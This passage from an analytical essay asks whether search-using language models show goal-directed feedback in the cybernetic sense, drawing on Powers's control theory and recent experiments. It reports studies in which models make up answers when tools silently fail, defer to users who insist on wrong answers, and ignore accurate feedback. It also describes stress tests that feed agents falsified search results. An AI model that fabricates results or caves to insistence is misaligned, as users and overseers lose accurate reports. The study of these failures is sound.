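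Without the training, repeated searching did worse than one fixed search. Jin and colleagues also tested IRCoT and Search-o1, two methods that rely on prompting to make a model search repeatedly. With the same 7-billion-weight model, these methods averaged 23.9% and 20.6%, against 30.4% for one fixed search.

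## Does a searching model meet the definition?

The search for the documentary about Finnish rock groups is a convenient test case. The trace is a handwritten example, so any conclusion about it applies to every system that behaves the same way, but does not show how often real models behave that way.

The first condition, that the object supplies its own energy, is easy to meet. The computer that runs the model draws its power from the mains, and a search result affects the next query without powering it.

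The second condition requires a final state that relates the object to something else. That state could be a correct answer, which agrees with the facts about the two films, or a supported answer, where the context contains evidence on every part of the question. The definition allows either, since an observer only has to be able to interpret the behaviour as directed there. Both are better candidates than simply ending with an answer, which a program that replied "The Saimaa Gesture" to every question would always do. A model can reach one of these goals without the other. The trace ends in a correct answer with incomplete support, because no search result describes *The Saimaa Gesture*. A model that finds an out-of-date page can end with a supported answer that is wrong.

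### The unobserved answer

A torpedo that steers by sound receives signals from the ship it is meant to hit. If the ship lies to the left, the sound is stronger on the left, and the difference shrinks as the torpedo turns, so each reading shows how much error remains. A searching model gets no comparable signal, because no search result is marked as the correct answer or shows how far the answer the model is about to produce is from the correct one.

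The thermostat has a milder form of the same problem. While the room is at 15 degrees, no 20-degree room exists to send a signal. The thermometer measures the actual room, and the controller compares the reading with the setting. The thermostat meets the third condition only if "signals from the goal" means signals from the object that the goal concerns. This interpretation makes no practical difference for the torpedo, since the ship is both the object concerned and the place to reach.

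On this reading, the searching model also meets the third condition. The page on *Adam Clayton Powell (film)* carries information about the film, just as the light entering a snake's eye carries information about a frog. The information about the film passes through more steps, because someone had to learn about the film and write the page, and mistakes can enter along the way. But Rosenblueth and colleagues set no limit on the number of steps.

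The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires an error that controls the next action. A thermostat can compare two temperatures. A searching model has a question and some passages of text, and the software does not subtract one from the other, so something else has to serve as the error.

The most obvious candidate for an error signal is a failed query. In step 1 of the trace, the model asks for a page that does not exist, and in step 2 it asks for one that does. This corrects an error in the search, but asking for the page on cheese would have corrected it equally well. Search-R1's software also adds a message when it finds neither a query nor an answer. That message is a clearer error signal, but it concerns only the model's use of the markers.

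The number of unanswered parts of the question is closer to what the user cares about. In the trace, the model has to settle whether each of two films is about Finnish rock groups. Both parts are still open after the failed search, and one is open after the second search. The count reaches zero in step 3 without new evidence, because the model assumes that one of the films must fit. The count therefore depends on what the model treats as settled. In the Apple Remote example, the model that gathered its facts only once could fill every gap, but its answer was still wrong.

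Of the candidates for an error signal, conflict between sources is most like a subtraction. Suppose one page lists 2,000 rooms for a hotel and another lists 3,000. The model searches for the dates of the two pages, finds that the hotel has grown, and keeps the later figure. The difference between the two figures in its context led to the next query, and the result resolved it. But a lack of conflict doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, because two pages can copy the same mistake, and a model could avoid all conflict by reading only one page.

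All three gaps can close while the answer is wrong. A thermostat with a faulty thermometer has the same weakness, since it can bring its reading to 20 degrees while the room is at 17. Success depends on how closely the gap a system senses tracks the actual gap, which it cannot sense.

### A reference value inside the system

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) tried to base psychology on control theory. He argued that control systems control what they sense by comparing it with a reference value inside the system. On this account, no signal has to come from the goal.

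Powers blamed much confusion on a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, in which an arrow labelled "input" enters from the left and meets the feedback signal at a subtractor. Psychologists took the arrow for a stimulus, such as a light or a sound, but it represents the reference value. Engineers draw it as coming from outside because the people who use a machine set its reference value. Powers argued that processes inside an organism set its reference value, and that stimuli enter on the feedback path. He wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose".

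He illustrated the point with a common laboratory task in which a person uses a control to hold a cursor beside a mark on a screen. The experimenter calls any distance between the two an error. But the person could just as easily keep the cursor a fixed distance above the mark, and then that distance would not be an error to the person. The experimenter can only stop and persuade the person to aim elsewhere. When instructions work, it is because the person adjusts an internal reference value to match them.

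The mathematics begins with two influences on what a system senses, its own output and everything else:

sensed quantity = effect of the system's output + effect of disturbances

Powers defined the reference value as the sensed quantity's value when there is no net disturbance. He then worked out how far a disturbance can move the quantity away from it:

deviation from the reference value = effect of the disturbance ÷ (1 − loop gain)

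The loop gain is how much the output changes for each unit of change in what the system senses, multiplied by how much the sensed quantity changes for each unit of output. If either number is zero, so is the loop gain, and a disturbance has its full effect. In his own tracking experiments, the loop gain was negative and typically at least 30 in size. At −30, a disturbance that would have moved the cursor 31 millimetres moves it only 1.

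This gives an observer a way to find a reference value without looking inside the system. Suppose a rat gets one food pellet for every 10 presses of a lever and settles at 20 presses a minute, which earns 2 pellets a minute. If 2 pellets a minute is its reference value, the theory predicts that the rat will press 40 times a minute when each pellet requires 20 presses. If each pellet still takes 10 presses but the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat should drop to 10 presses a minute, and with two free pellets it should stop. Powers reported that real animals press faster when each pellet takes more presses, and press less when some food is free.

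The same test would work on a searching model. The sensed quantity is how fully the context seems to answer the question, and the reference value is the level at which the model stops searching. A model that controls this quantity should search less if someone adds a useful passage to its context, and search again if someone replaces a good result with a useless one. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this, but the test makes sense even though the model never observes the correct answer.

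Powers therefore answers part of the objection. A system can correct its course without any signal from the goal, provided that it can sense its present state and has something to compare it with. The remaining problem is the link between what the system senses and the goal. A pilot who keeps the artificial horizon centred controls how the instrument looks, and the plane flies level only if the instrument is accurate. Powers called such results side effects. Similarly, a searching model controls whether its context looks sufficient, and a correct answer is a side effect. The link between the two depends on the model's assessment of sufficiency, which training shaped by rewarding right answers to other questions. The model's connection with correct answers was therefore established before the search began, just as a thermometer's connection with true temperature is established when its maker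 calibrates it.

The account also leaves open where a reference value comes from. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) points out that people choose a thermostat's target value and also design the rule that leads from circumstances to a target. The paper contrasts the thermostat with trained agents that compare incoming feedback with a record of their own earlier output. A searching model is a mixed case, because the user supplies the question but nobody wrote a rule for what counts as enough evidence to answer it.

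### Correction and branching

A model can use a result to choose its next step without correcting an error. When a traveller looking for a village reads a signpost at a fork and turns left, the new information determines the route, but the traveller had not gone wrong before reaching the sign. This is branching, whereas it would be correction if the traveller had turned right, noticed that the village was getting further away, and gone back.

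Two guessing games show the difference between negative feedback and merely reducing uncertainty. In the first, one player thinks of a number from 1 to 100 and answers each guess with "higher" or "lower". Each answer gives the direction of the error, and the next guess corrects for it. In the second, the player thinks of one of 1,024 objects on a numbered list and answers yes or no. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so ten questions are enough. But the guesser could write all ten in advance, one for each digit of the object's number in binary. The answers would still identify the object, even though none of them affected a later question. So the fact that a searching model steadily learns more about a question doesn't show that it uses negative feedback.

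The search about the Colorado orogeny contains both branching and correction. The model branches when it uses the name "High Plains" from one result in its next query. Changing that query to "High Plains (United States)" is correction, because the previous result did not provide what the model was searching for and the new query fixed that.

In the documentary trace, step 2 is a correction. The move from step 2 to step 3 is closer to branching, because the second search succeeds and its result determines the answer.

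A corrected query is weak evidence by itself, because a fixed rule could have produced it. A program that always tried the suggested title ending in "(film)" would make the same move in step 2. To distinguish correction from a fixed rule, an observer has to change the result and see whether the next query changes in a way that still moves toward the goal. If the list had offered "Adam Clayton Powell (documentary)" instead, a model using feedback to correct its search would have chosen that title, while the fixed rule would have failed.

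Powers described a trap that affects such tests. A bird whose eyes cannot move in its head turns to follow an insect, and the angle of its head matches the insect's position almost perfectly. This match only reflects geometry, because any good control system that keeps the image centred has to turn by the same amount, but an observer could mistake it for a law about the bird's nervous system. Similarly, if models respond to failure by adding a word in brackets, the pattern may show more about Wikipedia than about the models, because Wikipedia uses bracketed words to separate pages with similar names.

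Searching happens in turns, whereas a room's temperature changes continuously. Powers's calculations show that a process can run in separate steps and still be a feedback loop. When he calculated a loop with strong feedback one step at a time, it became unstable unless each step made only part of the indicated change. With a loop gain of −30, making 1/31 of the change reaches the final value in one step, and making 2/31 causes the loop to oscillate forever. Below 2/31, the stepwise loop settles at the same value as the continuous one. This method doesn't transfer directly to searching, because a query is a string of words and a model can't change it by an exact fraction.

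### One look, or none

A model that answers after one fixed search closely resembles the snake. If the results concern the wrong film, the model cannot search again, just as the snake cannot turn in mid-strike. One difference is that the snake points its own eyes at the frog, while the model does not choose the query. Even so, the results reach the model and direct its answer, which is all the broad reading requires.

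An answer given without any search is harder to classify. The snake sees the frog just before it strikes, but the model has only the question, which usually describes the answer without stating it. The information that directs the answer comes from training, when text about the world changed the model's weights. The model is therefore more like a snake that strikes where it saw a frog last month. The snake misses if the frog has moved, and the model gives the wrong answer if the hotel has added rooms since the training text was written.

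Whether this passes the broad reading depends on when the behaviour begins. "At some time" could include training, in which case almost anything the model learned counts as guided by a signal. If the behaviour begins when the question arrives, the model is more like the machine that someone sets to hit a lamp it cannot detect. Starting from the question is more sensible, because if earlier adjustments counted, a clock once set by the sun would count as guided by signals from the sun for as long as it ran.

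A model without search still takes in its own earlier tokens each time it produces a new one. It can write that 17 times 6 is 112 and later correct this to 102. Whether this is feedback depends on what the object includes, because Rosenblueth and colleagues counted only events outside the object as input. The model's earlier words are input if the object is only the weights, but if the object also includes the context, rereading them is an internal process.

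The same difficulty arises with people. Wiener counted the sensation missing from his tabes patient's legs as feedback, although the legs are part of the patient. Anyone who rejects all signals from within the body would have to reject this example too. But the signal from a leg shows where the leg is, which may not be where the brain sent it if the ground is uneven. The words a model writes, by contrast, normally come back to it unchanged.

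Rereading can therefore correct some mistakes and not others. The product of 17 and 6 follows from the question, so the model can check its answer by dividing 102 by 17. If the question is about the subject of a Finnish documentary, which can't be worked out from the question alone, the model may reread its answer and change it, perhaps for the better, but that text contains no new signal from the film. Returned text is feedback in the engineers' wide sense, but it becomes negative feedback only if the model compares it with a standard and reduces the difference.

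### Which system is under test?

Several of these verdicts depend on where the observer draws the boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general depends on the observer's choice of reference frame. It takes four conditions for agency from earlier work: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that whether a thermostat meets them depends on this choice, because an observer can draw its boundary and describe its goal in several ways.

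If we draw the boundary around the weights alone, the searching model fits the definition poorly. The weights are numbers, and without a computer to run them they supply no energy, like a thermostat without a furnace. They also don't contain the goal, because the same weights can serve thousands of users at once, and only one of them may be asking about Finnish rock groups.

The natural boundary of the system includes the weights, the software, the computer and the context. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a language model from a "language agent", the larger system that software builds around it. Its main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each character starts with a written backstory that includes its goals and keeps a growing record of what it observes. The model processes these texts, but the program determines which texts reach the model and how they lead to action.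 This is why one sentence works as a goal and another as an observation. Likewise, the question in a search can act as a reference value only because the software keeps it in the context for every run. With this boundary, queries are outputs, search results are inputs from outside, and the model's notes are internal.

An observer could also count the search engine as part of the system. Jin and colleagues tested Search-R1 on a stored copy of Wikipedia, so the observer could treat the copy, the engine and the model as a single object. Nothing would enter that object after the question, because the search would happen inside it. Drawing the boundary there is legitimate, but it hides the behaviour under test, just as a boundary around the thermostat, the furnace and the room would hide the heating.

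A still wider boundary includes the user. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes agentic systems through the interaction of humans, agents and their environment. If the model answers "Siri Remote" and the user, who owns an Apple Remote, replies that this is wrong, the loop now includes a signal about the real error. This makes the fourth condition easy to meet. But the user made the comparison, so the verdict applies to the model and user together. Including the user also helps only when the user can judge the answer, and many people ask a question because they cannot judge the answer themselves.

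An observer is partly free to choose where to draw the system's boundary, but once it is drawn, the results are not arbitrary. If the boundary encloses the whole searching system, anyone can alter a search result and record the next query.

### A mapping with no reference signal

Wang and colleagues make the most direct case that a searching model meets the definition. They call language-model systems that act over many steps "foundation agents" and describe them as control systems. They say their equation for the loop "makes the cybernetic correspondence precise", with the context as the state, the model as the regulator and the tool results as the feedback signal.

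Their own summary of classical control shows what the equation leaves out. In the classical version, a controller's action is K × (r − y), the gain times the gap between the reference signal r and the measured output y. In the version for language models, the next action depends on the context, and r does not appear. One can say that r is in the context because the question is, but the equation would also hold for a model that moved further from its goal at each step or ignored every result. The equation describes a loop that could carry feedback, and the fourth condition requires more than that.

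Wang and colleagues use "feedback blindness" for a model's tendency to repeat its earlier plan without taking tool results into account. For automated research, they describe a fuller loop in which new evidence updates a set of hypotheses, and the next search depends on those hypotheses and the research goal. They warn that papers may pile up in the context while the hypotheses stay the same. If that happens, the system makes no corrections even though it has every part of the loop.

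Their proposed remedies restore the missing comparison. In programming, the software can run a set of tests after every change and require the model to diagnose each failure before editing again. If 3 of 10 tests fail, that count measures the error. In research, they propose that the model label each piece of evidence as supporting, contradicting or uninformative, and aim its next query at the most uncertain hypothesis. They rate the feedback in research as worse than in programming because the evidence is sparse and arrives late.

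They also describe "goal drift", in which a long context gradually crowds out the original task. For programming, they suggest putting a summary of the goal back into the context every 20 to 50 steps. A searching model receives both the question and the results as text, and enough results can weaken the effect of the question. A thermostat does not have this problem, because it does not accumulate past readings alongside its temperature setting.

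*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) goes further than this mapping by placing AI agents inside feedback control loops and treating tool outputs and internal memory as parts of one closed-loop system. It defines five levels of agency, from a fixed control law up to a system that creates its own control structure and objectives as it runs. The upper levels expose another gap in the fourth condition. A thermostat that could turn its own dial would remove a 5-degree error at once by changing the setting from 20 to 15. A searching model does something similar when it decides that a partial answer is good enough. It removes the error by changing the reference value, without improving the answer.

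### Is a language model only driven by stimuli?

The argument that a searching model does not meet the definition is usually attributed to Michael Tomasello, a psychologist known for comparing human children with great apes. Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency*, an unsigned summary of his 2025 work, reports that he considers a thermostat a simple goal-directed agent but a language model "stimulus-driven". The thermostat acts on the difference between its target temperature and the room's, while the language model responds to prompts without maintaining a goal and pursuing it through its own perception and action.

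This attribution is uncertain, because a second page on the same site, You On AI Field Guide's *Michael Tomasello*, reports almost the reverse, that language models are closer to a thermostat than to living agents. Both pages cite Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, whose abstract mentions neither thermostats nor language models. It proposes that designers of human-like AI study how increasingly complex forms of agency evolved in the line leading to humans. The abstract of a companion article, Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, distinguishes types of agent by how they regulate themselves. The argument from stimulus and response still deserves an answer, whoever first made it.

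Orange Pill Wiki presents the argument as one about a model in ordinary conversation, where a person provides input, the machine provides output, and the person judges the result. The loop is open because the machine receives no information about what its output achieves. This describes a model without search, but not one that sends a query, reads the results and sends a different query. The wiki also reports a concession that systems able to perceive and act in a virtual environment might count as goal-directed. A search engine is a limited environment, but a searching model acts on it and receives the consequences.

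One part of the argument still applies, the claim that language models keep no goal of their own. Calling the model stimulus-driven does not establish this, because a thermostat's switching also depends on its inputs, the setting and the temperature reading. Powers's complaint about Wiener's diagram is relevant here, since people may be treating the user's question as a stimulus when it serves as the loop's reference value. If so, the user's question sets what the model works towards, and the search results are the stimuli. Whether the question has that role depends on how the model behaves when the results change.

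*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says a thermostat fails the minimum for agency, because it has little more than a set value and only compares the temperature against it. The paper gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback, since it senses the effect of its own switching. The 1943 definition does not mention agency, so a thermostat with its furnace can be teleological in the 1943 sense without being an agent.

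### The verdict under each reading

The table below draws the boundary around the model, its software, its computer and its context. It starts the behaviour when the question arrives.

| | No search | One fixed search | Searching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies its own energy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a final condition | Yes, a correct answer | Yes, a correct answer | Yes, a correct or a supported answer |
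| Receives signals from what the goal concerns | No, only during training | Yes, once | Yes, after each search |
| Error changes the next action so as to reduce itself | Only for slips it can find in its own text | Only for slips it can find in its text or the results | Yes, when it corrects a query or a draft answer |
| Broad reading | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Narrow reading | Fails | Fails | Passes for some searches |

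On the broad reading, a searching model is purposive, but so is a model that receives a single set of unrequested results. Changing a search after a bad result has no special importance on this reading.

On the narrow reading, a model can meet the definition in one search and not in another. It fails if it finds the answer with its first query, because it has corrected nothing, or if it works through a list of queries regardless of the results, because it is then running open loop. The documentary trace meets the definition because of step 2, but only if the model would have changed its query appropriately had the tool returned a different list.

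Whether the model meets the definition also depends on the goal. If the goal is a supported answer, the model can meet the narrow reading, because it can detect a missing page or an unanswered part of the question and act on it. If the goal is a correct answer, the model meets that reading only to the extent that the gaps it can detect track the difference between its answer and the correct one, which it can't detect. They track it when a reliable source contradicts a draft answer and the model changes the draft. But when every source repeats the same mistake, the model can close every gap it can detect and still stop at the wrong answer.

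## Do searching models really correct their course?

A searching model may ignore its search results, which Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness. It may still produce much the same list of queries as a model that uses its results.

Early work gave reason to doubt that searching models correct their course. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) altered the worked examples that ReAct puts in the context. The content of the written thoughts had little effect on success, while the similarity between the example tasks and the new task mattered much more. Some of ReAct's apparent correction may therefore be imitation of a pattern. Search-R1 has no worked examples to imitate, but its training could have given it a fixed routine. Testing for this requires interfering with the search results.

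### Powers's test

Powers proposed a test to find out what a system controls. An observer guesses which quantity the system keeps constant, disturbs that quantity, and watches whether the system opposes the disturbance. If the quantity changes as much as the disturbance alone would change it, the guess was wrong.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*, applies the test to a Mr Smith who is walking down a street. His walk has many effects, including exercise and worn shoes. An observer who suspects that he wants a newspaper can tell him that the corner store has run out but a machine in the other direction still has some. If he turns round, her guess passes the test. If she suspects that he wants exercise, she can offer him a lift, which he should refuse if she is right. She could also ask him, but he might hide his reasons or not know them. The same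 caution applies to a model's written thoughts. In the documentary trace, the model writes in its opening thought that it will search for *The Saimaa Gesture*, but it never does.

In Powers's laboratory version, a person watches four cursors, each of which drifts up and down under its own random disturbance. One handle moves all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. The person picks one cursor and holds it steady. To find out which, Powers calculates a stability factor for each:

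S = 1 − √(expected variance ÷ observed variance)

The expected variance is how much the cursor would move if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated. S is near 0 for an uncontrolled cursor and positive if the handle adds to the disturbance's effect. The controlled cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, so it moved a fifth to a tenth as much as expected.

A system can control only what it senses, so Powers also tested whether the person needed to see the chosen cursor to control it. When he covered that cursor with a strip of cardboard, the person lost control of it. Covering the other three cursors had no effect.

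### Disturbing the documentary search

In step 2 of the documentary trace, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell (film)" returns a page about a film on an African-American politician. In step 3, the model answers "The Saimaa Gesture". Suppose an observer guesses that the model controls how fully its context answers the question. To test this, she can stop the trace just after the step 2 query, replace the result, and let the model continue.

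| Replacement for the step 2 result | Next steps that count as correction | Next steps that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: a page about cheese | Rewording the query, or searching for *The Saimaa Gesture* | Answering as before, or repeating the query unchanged |
| False: a page describing the film as a documentary about Finnish rock groups | Searching for the other film, then looking for a further source when the two pages conflict | Answering "Adam Clayton Powell" at once |
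| Error message: the search engine did not respond | Trying the query again, then taking another route if it still fails | Making up what the page would have said |

The false page is the hardest case to score. When a model answers "Adam Clayton Powell", the search result has controlled its answer, just as a faulty thermometer controls a thermostat. The changed answer proves that the result had an effect, but the effect was to pass the disturbance on to the answer. Nothing on the page shows that it is false, so the model can oppose the disturbance only by checking another source.

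Whether repeating a query counts as correction depends on why the first attempt failed. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a framework for damaging tools on purpose, distinguishes failures that clear on a retry, failures that persist, and failures that give no explicit signal. Repeating a query is sensible after a timeout but useless if the search engine always returns the same page for the same words. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes a set-up in which a second model rewrites live search results to assert a chosen wrong answer, and repeating the exact query returns the same altered results.

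A single run proves little because models choose their words partly at random. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) therefore compares each damaged run with the state the same model reaches when nothing goes wrong, and uses two undamaged runs to estimate how much changes by chance. In the documentary search, if the model answered immediately in 18 of 20 runs with the original page but in only 5 of 20 with the page about cheese, the result would clearly be affecting its next step. If the model searched again equally often whatever the page contained, it would be following a routine.

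### Announced and silent failures

Several experiments come close to this test by breaking a model's tools. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four tool-using systems 30 tasks involving files, databases, a small web server and typed commands, and introduced nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. The systems recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%.

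The kind of fault mattered more than the model. The systems tended to admit failure when a tool refused a request, but they made up an answer in as many as 38% of runs when it returned only part of the data. A tool that returns 40 of 100 rows, for instance, still gives the model something to add up. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* similarly reports that, over 1,920 trials with one fault each, models noticed explicit errors more readily than silent ones, where the model has to work out for itself that something is missing.

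Most of the benefit of feedback may come from noticing the failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a study of models that write database queries, in which raw error messages helped about as much as feedback based on the structure of the database. The improvement came from detecting the failure and trying again.

More reasoning does not reliably help a model notice faults, and a model that writes more and takes more actions is not necessarily correcting more. Kaynar and colleagues found that invented answers rose by 8.3 percentage points when they removed the models' written reasoning. But *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that reasoning models noticed fewer faults than models from the same family trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models also took more actions, with no net gain in recovery. The two findings are compatible, since removing a model's reasoning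 is different from comparing two models with different training.

Outside help had a clearer effect. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checked the model's claims against the tools' output and sent it instructions when a claim did not match. Correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. This improvement belongs to the model and monitor together, just as an improvement after a user points out a mistake belongs to the model and user together. *Bench2Robust* also reports large gains, without further training, from giving models a list of alternative tools and a record of how often recovery had worked.

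### Bad search results

These experiments mostly concern tools in general. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) damaged search results specifically in *DeepStress*. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one short page for each query, and they controlled how often the page was irrelevant, false or obviously from a junk website. They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of harder questions that models can rarely answer from memory. Each system could search up to 100 times per question.

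The table shows three of the systems, with scores averaged over the three kinds of damage. Cost is a weighted count of the text a system reads, the text it writes and the searches it makes.

| System | Measure | All pages good | Half the pages bad | All pages bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | Right answers | 83% | 76% | 41% |
| | Cost | 6,500 | 10,200 | 22,700 |
| Search-R1 | Right answers | 80% | 65% | 35% |
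| | Cost | 2,800 | 2,900 | 5,200 |
| AutoRefine | Right answers | 67% | 47% | 28% |
| | Cost | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

We can use these figures to do a rough version of Powers's calculation. If a system searched once and used whatever page came back, its score with half the pages bad should be about midway between the other two scores. For AutoRefine, a small model trained to refine its evidence before answering, the midpoint is 47.5%. It scored 47%, so it offset none of the expected loss. GPT-5-nano scored 76%, compared with a midpoint of 62%, so it offset about two-thirds of the expected loss, while Search-R1 offset about a third.

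A system that always made several searches would also beat the midpoint without reacting to anything, because it would have more chances to find a good page. GPT-5-nano probably did more than this, since its cost rose by more than half when half the pages were bad. About 30% of its queries contained an exact phrase in quotation marks when the pages were good, compared with about 50% when they were irrelevant. When pages came from junk websites, the GPT systems more often named a particular source in the query. These changes suit the fault, which is the kind of evidence needed for the fourth condition for teleological behaviour. Rousseau and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

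Some systems flagged irrelevant pages but still gave more wrong answers. When every page was irrelevant, SpiqaDR, a small model trained to search scientific papers, flagged this in nearly all the reasoning steps that Rousseau and colleagues sampled from HotpotQA. Its wrong answers rose from 30.5% to 52.2% over the two sets of questions, although it also declined to answer more often. Search-R1 almost never flagged bad pages, and its wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%.

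False pages did more harm than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, a model trained to write long research answers, gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs when every page was irrelevant and in 59.1% when every page was false. A false page appears to supply the missing information, whereas an irrelevant page leaves it visibly missing. When only half the pages were false, repeated searching could in principle expose them, because the true pages agreed with one another and the false ones did not necessarily.

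Right answers in these conditions do not always show that a model corrected its course. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 60% of questions correctly although every page it received was false. But every system still answered a fair share of the HotpotQA questions when Rousseau and colleagues took away the search tool and all the pages. This test is the equivalent of Powers's cardboard strip, and it suggests that many of the right answers came from memory rather than from opposition to the disturbance. On BrowseComp-Plus, where memory is little help, scores with false pages fell almost to zero.

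A true page can still mislead a model. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions so that their answers changed, then added true documents about the rewritten questions to the collection. For example, if the original question asked who won a prize in 1998, the new document might name the 1999 winner. Across 12 pairings of model and question set, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3. A model that checked only whether such a page was true would find nothing to correct, so it also has to compare the page with the exact wording of the question.

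### Leaving a wrong first answer

A harder test is whether a model can give up an answer it has already stated. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, first asked models BrowseComp-Plus questions without evidence and recorded their wrong answers. They then put each model's mistake back into the conversation, either as something the model had said earlier or as a claim by the user.

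In one experiment, the models could not search but were given passages that either contained the right answer or covered a related topic at about the same length. Even after a confident statement of the wrong answer, the passages containing the right answer raised accuracy by an average of 83.4 points across four models. So what a model reads can greatly affect its answer, and most of these models dropped their mistake when given the right passage.

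Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model with about 30 billion weights, was the exception. With the right passages and no earlier answer, it was correct 73.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57.2% when its confident mistake was in the conversation, and to 40.3% when a user insisted on the mistake and asked for confirmation. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, lost 12.6 points when the user insisted, but more often by declining to answer than by agreeing. When the models had only unhelpful passages, they were much more likely to repeat the mistake. After a confident statement of it, 81.8% of their definite answers repeated it.

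The models did worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. Pagadala and colleagues let Nemotron and Qwen3.5, a model of similar size, search for up to 20 rounds. Each search returned five titles with short previews, and the model could choose which pages to open. In some runs, they put the right page at the top of the first list of results, and in others they placed the decisive passage in the model's context.

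| | Nemotron, no earlier answer | Nemotron, earlier wrong answer | Qwen3.5, no earlier answer | Qwen3.5, earlier wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive page, ordinary search | 19% | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| Opened a decisive page, right page listed first | 38% | 46% | 40% | 36% |
| Answered correctly, decisive passage in context | 12 of 26 | 9 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

Most runs did not open the decisive page even when it was the top search result. A better search engine may therefore do little to help models correct their course. In a separate comparison, searches that returned 20 results instead of five found more of the right pages, but accuracy changed by only about half a point, with a margin of error of roughly five points either way.

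The previous section suggested that a model controlling the sufficiency of its context should search less when someone adds a useful passage, and the last row comes close to testing this. With the decisive passage in context, Qwen3.5 made about eight searches per question, roughly half as many as in the other conditions. But in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit and then returned no answer, although the passage had been in its context from the start.

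The order in which a model sees evidence can also keep it on a wrong lead. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) finds that final answers depend more on early evidence when models search for and open documents themselves than when they receive everything at the start. A searching model's first result can shape its next query, and therefore what it finds later.

A separate checker can break this chain. *FALCA* (2026) describes a system in which one model searches and another looks for evidence against its current answer. In one example, the question was about an Indian sportsperson, and the searching model settled on Joseph G Abraham, who fitted the clues about an award and a gold medal. The checker reported that he was born after Indian independence and had won his medal in Guangzhou, although the question required a capital city. It recommended looking for gold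 medallists born before independence. The searching model dropped Abraham, rejected another wrong candidate and found the verified answer, Tulsidas Balaram. This is a clear case of negative feedback, because the report identified the error and gave the direction in which to correct it, but one chosen example does not show how often this works.

### Near-ideal corrections

Producing such reports would be the only difficulty if models always acted on them. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so on tasks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. When a model gave a wrong answer, a second model that could see the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing that answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. The five models tested included Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025.

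The feedback helped a great deal, mostly in the first two to four attempts. Detailed explanations also worked better than the message "The answer is wrong!", which reports an error without giving its direction. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points more than without them.

Every model still scored lower than it would have by using all the feedback. The best were 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For the two versions of Claude, between 62.8% and 100% of the errors that remained after ten attempts, depending on the task, came from failing to act on clear and accurate feedback. These percentages exclude the problems the models solved, so they do not mean that the models ignored most of the feedback they received.

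The models resisted feedback even on multiple-choice questions, where a model that learns that A is wrong can try B and then C. They often stayed with one or two options through repeated corrections. Jiang and colleagues got better results by having the model generate 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed, but scores remained below the target. They found no link between resistance and how confident the model was, how familiar the subject was or how many steps the problem needed.

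In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models of the time to review their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and accuracy often fell. Newer models can repair more on their own. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares a larger and a smaller model on flawed responses. For flaws that arose naturally, the larger model fixed 70% without feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller one fixed 26% and 53%. But this experiment used responses that needed fixing, whereas the 2023 models also had to recognise which of their answers to leave alone.

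### When the loop works against the goal

Searching can also lead a model away from a right answer. In some of their runs, Pagadala and colleagues began the conversation with the correct answer, worded as an uncertain guess. Qwen3.5 ended with the correct answer in 46% of these runs, and Nemotron in 34%. The models had good reason to check an uncertain guess, but checking often left them with a worse answer or none.

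Nemotron's results with the decisive passages show more directly that searching can lower accuracy. When it received the passages and could not search, it answered 89% of the questions correctly. When it received the same passages and could also search, it answered correctly in 21 of 52 runs (40%). The two set-ups differed in other ways, and the scoring rejected a few right answers because of their formatting, but neither seems likely to explain so large a gap.

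Greater reasoning effort can have a similar effect. In Rousseau and colleagues' experiment, when every page was good, GPT-5-mini answered 81% of questions correctly at medium effort but only 63% at high effort, where it used up its 100 searches without answering in 32% of runs. A model that always judges its evidence insufficient keeps searching, like a heater that never switches off. Bad pages make the problem worse. Rousseau and colleagues note that Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, that models search more when results are noisy.

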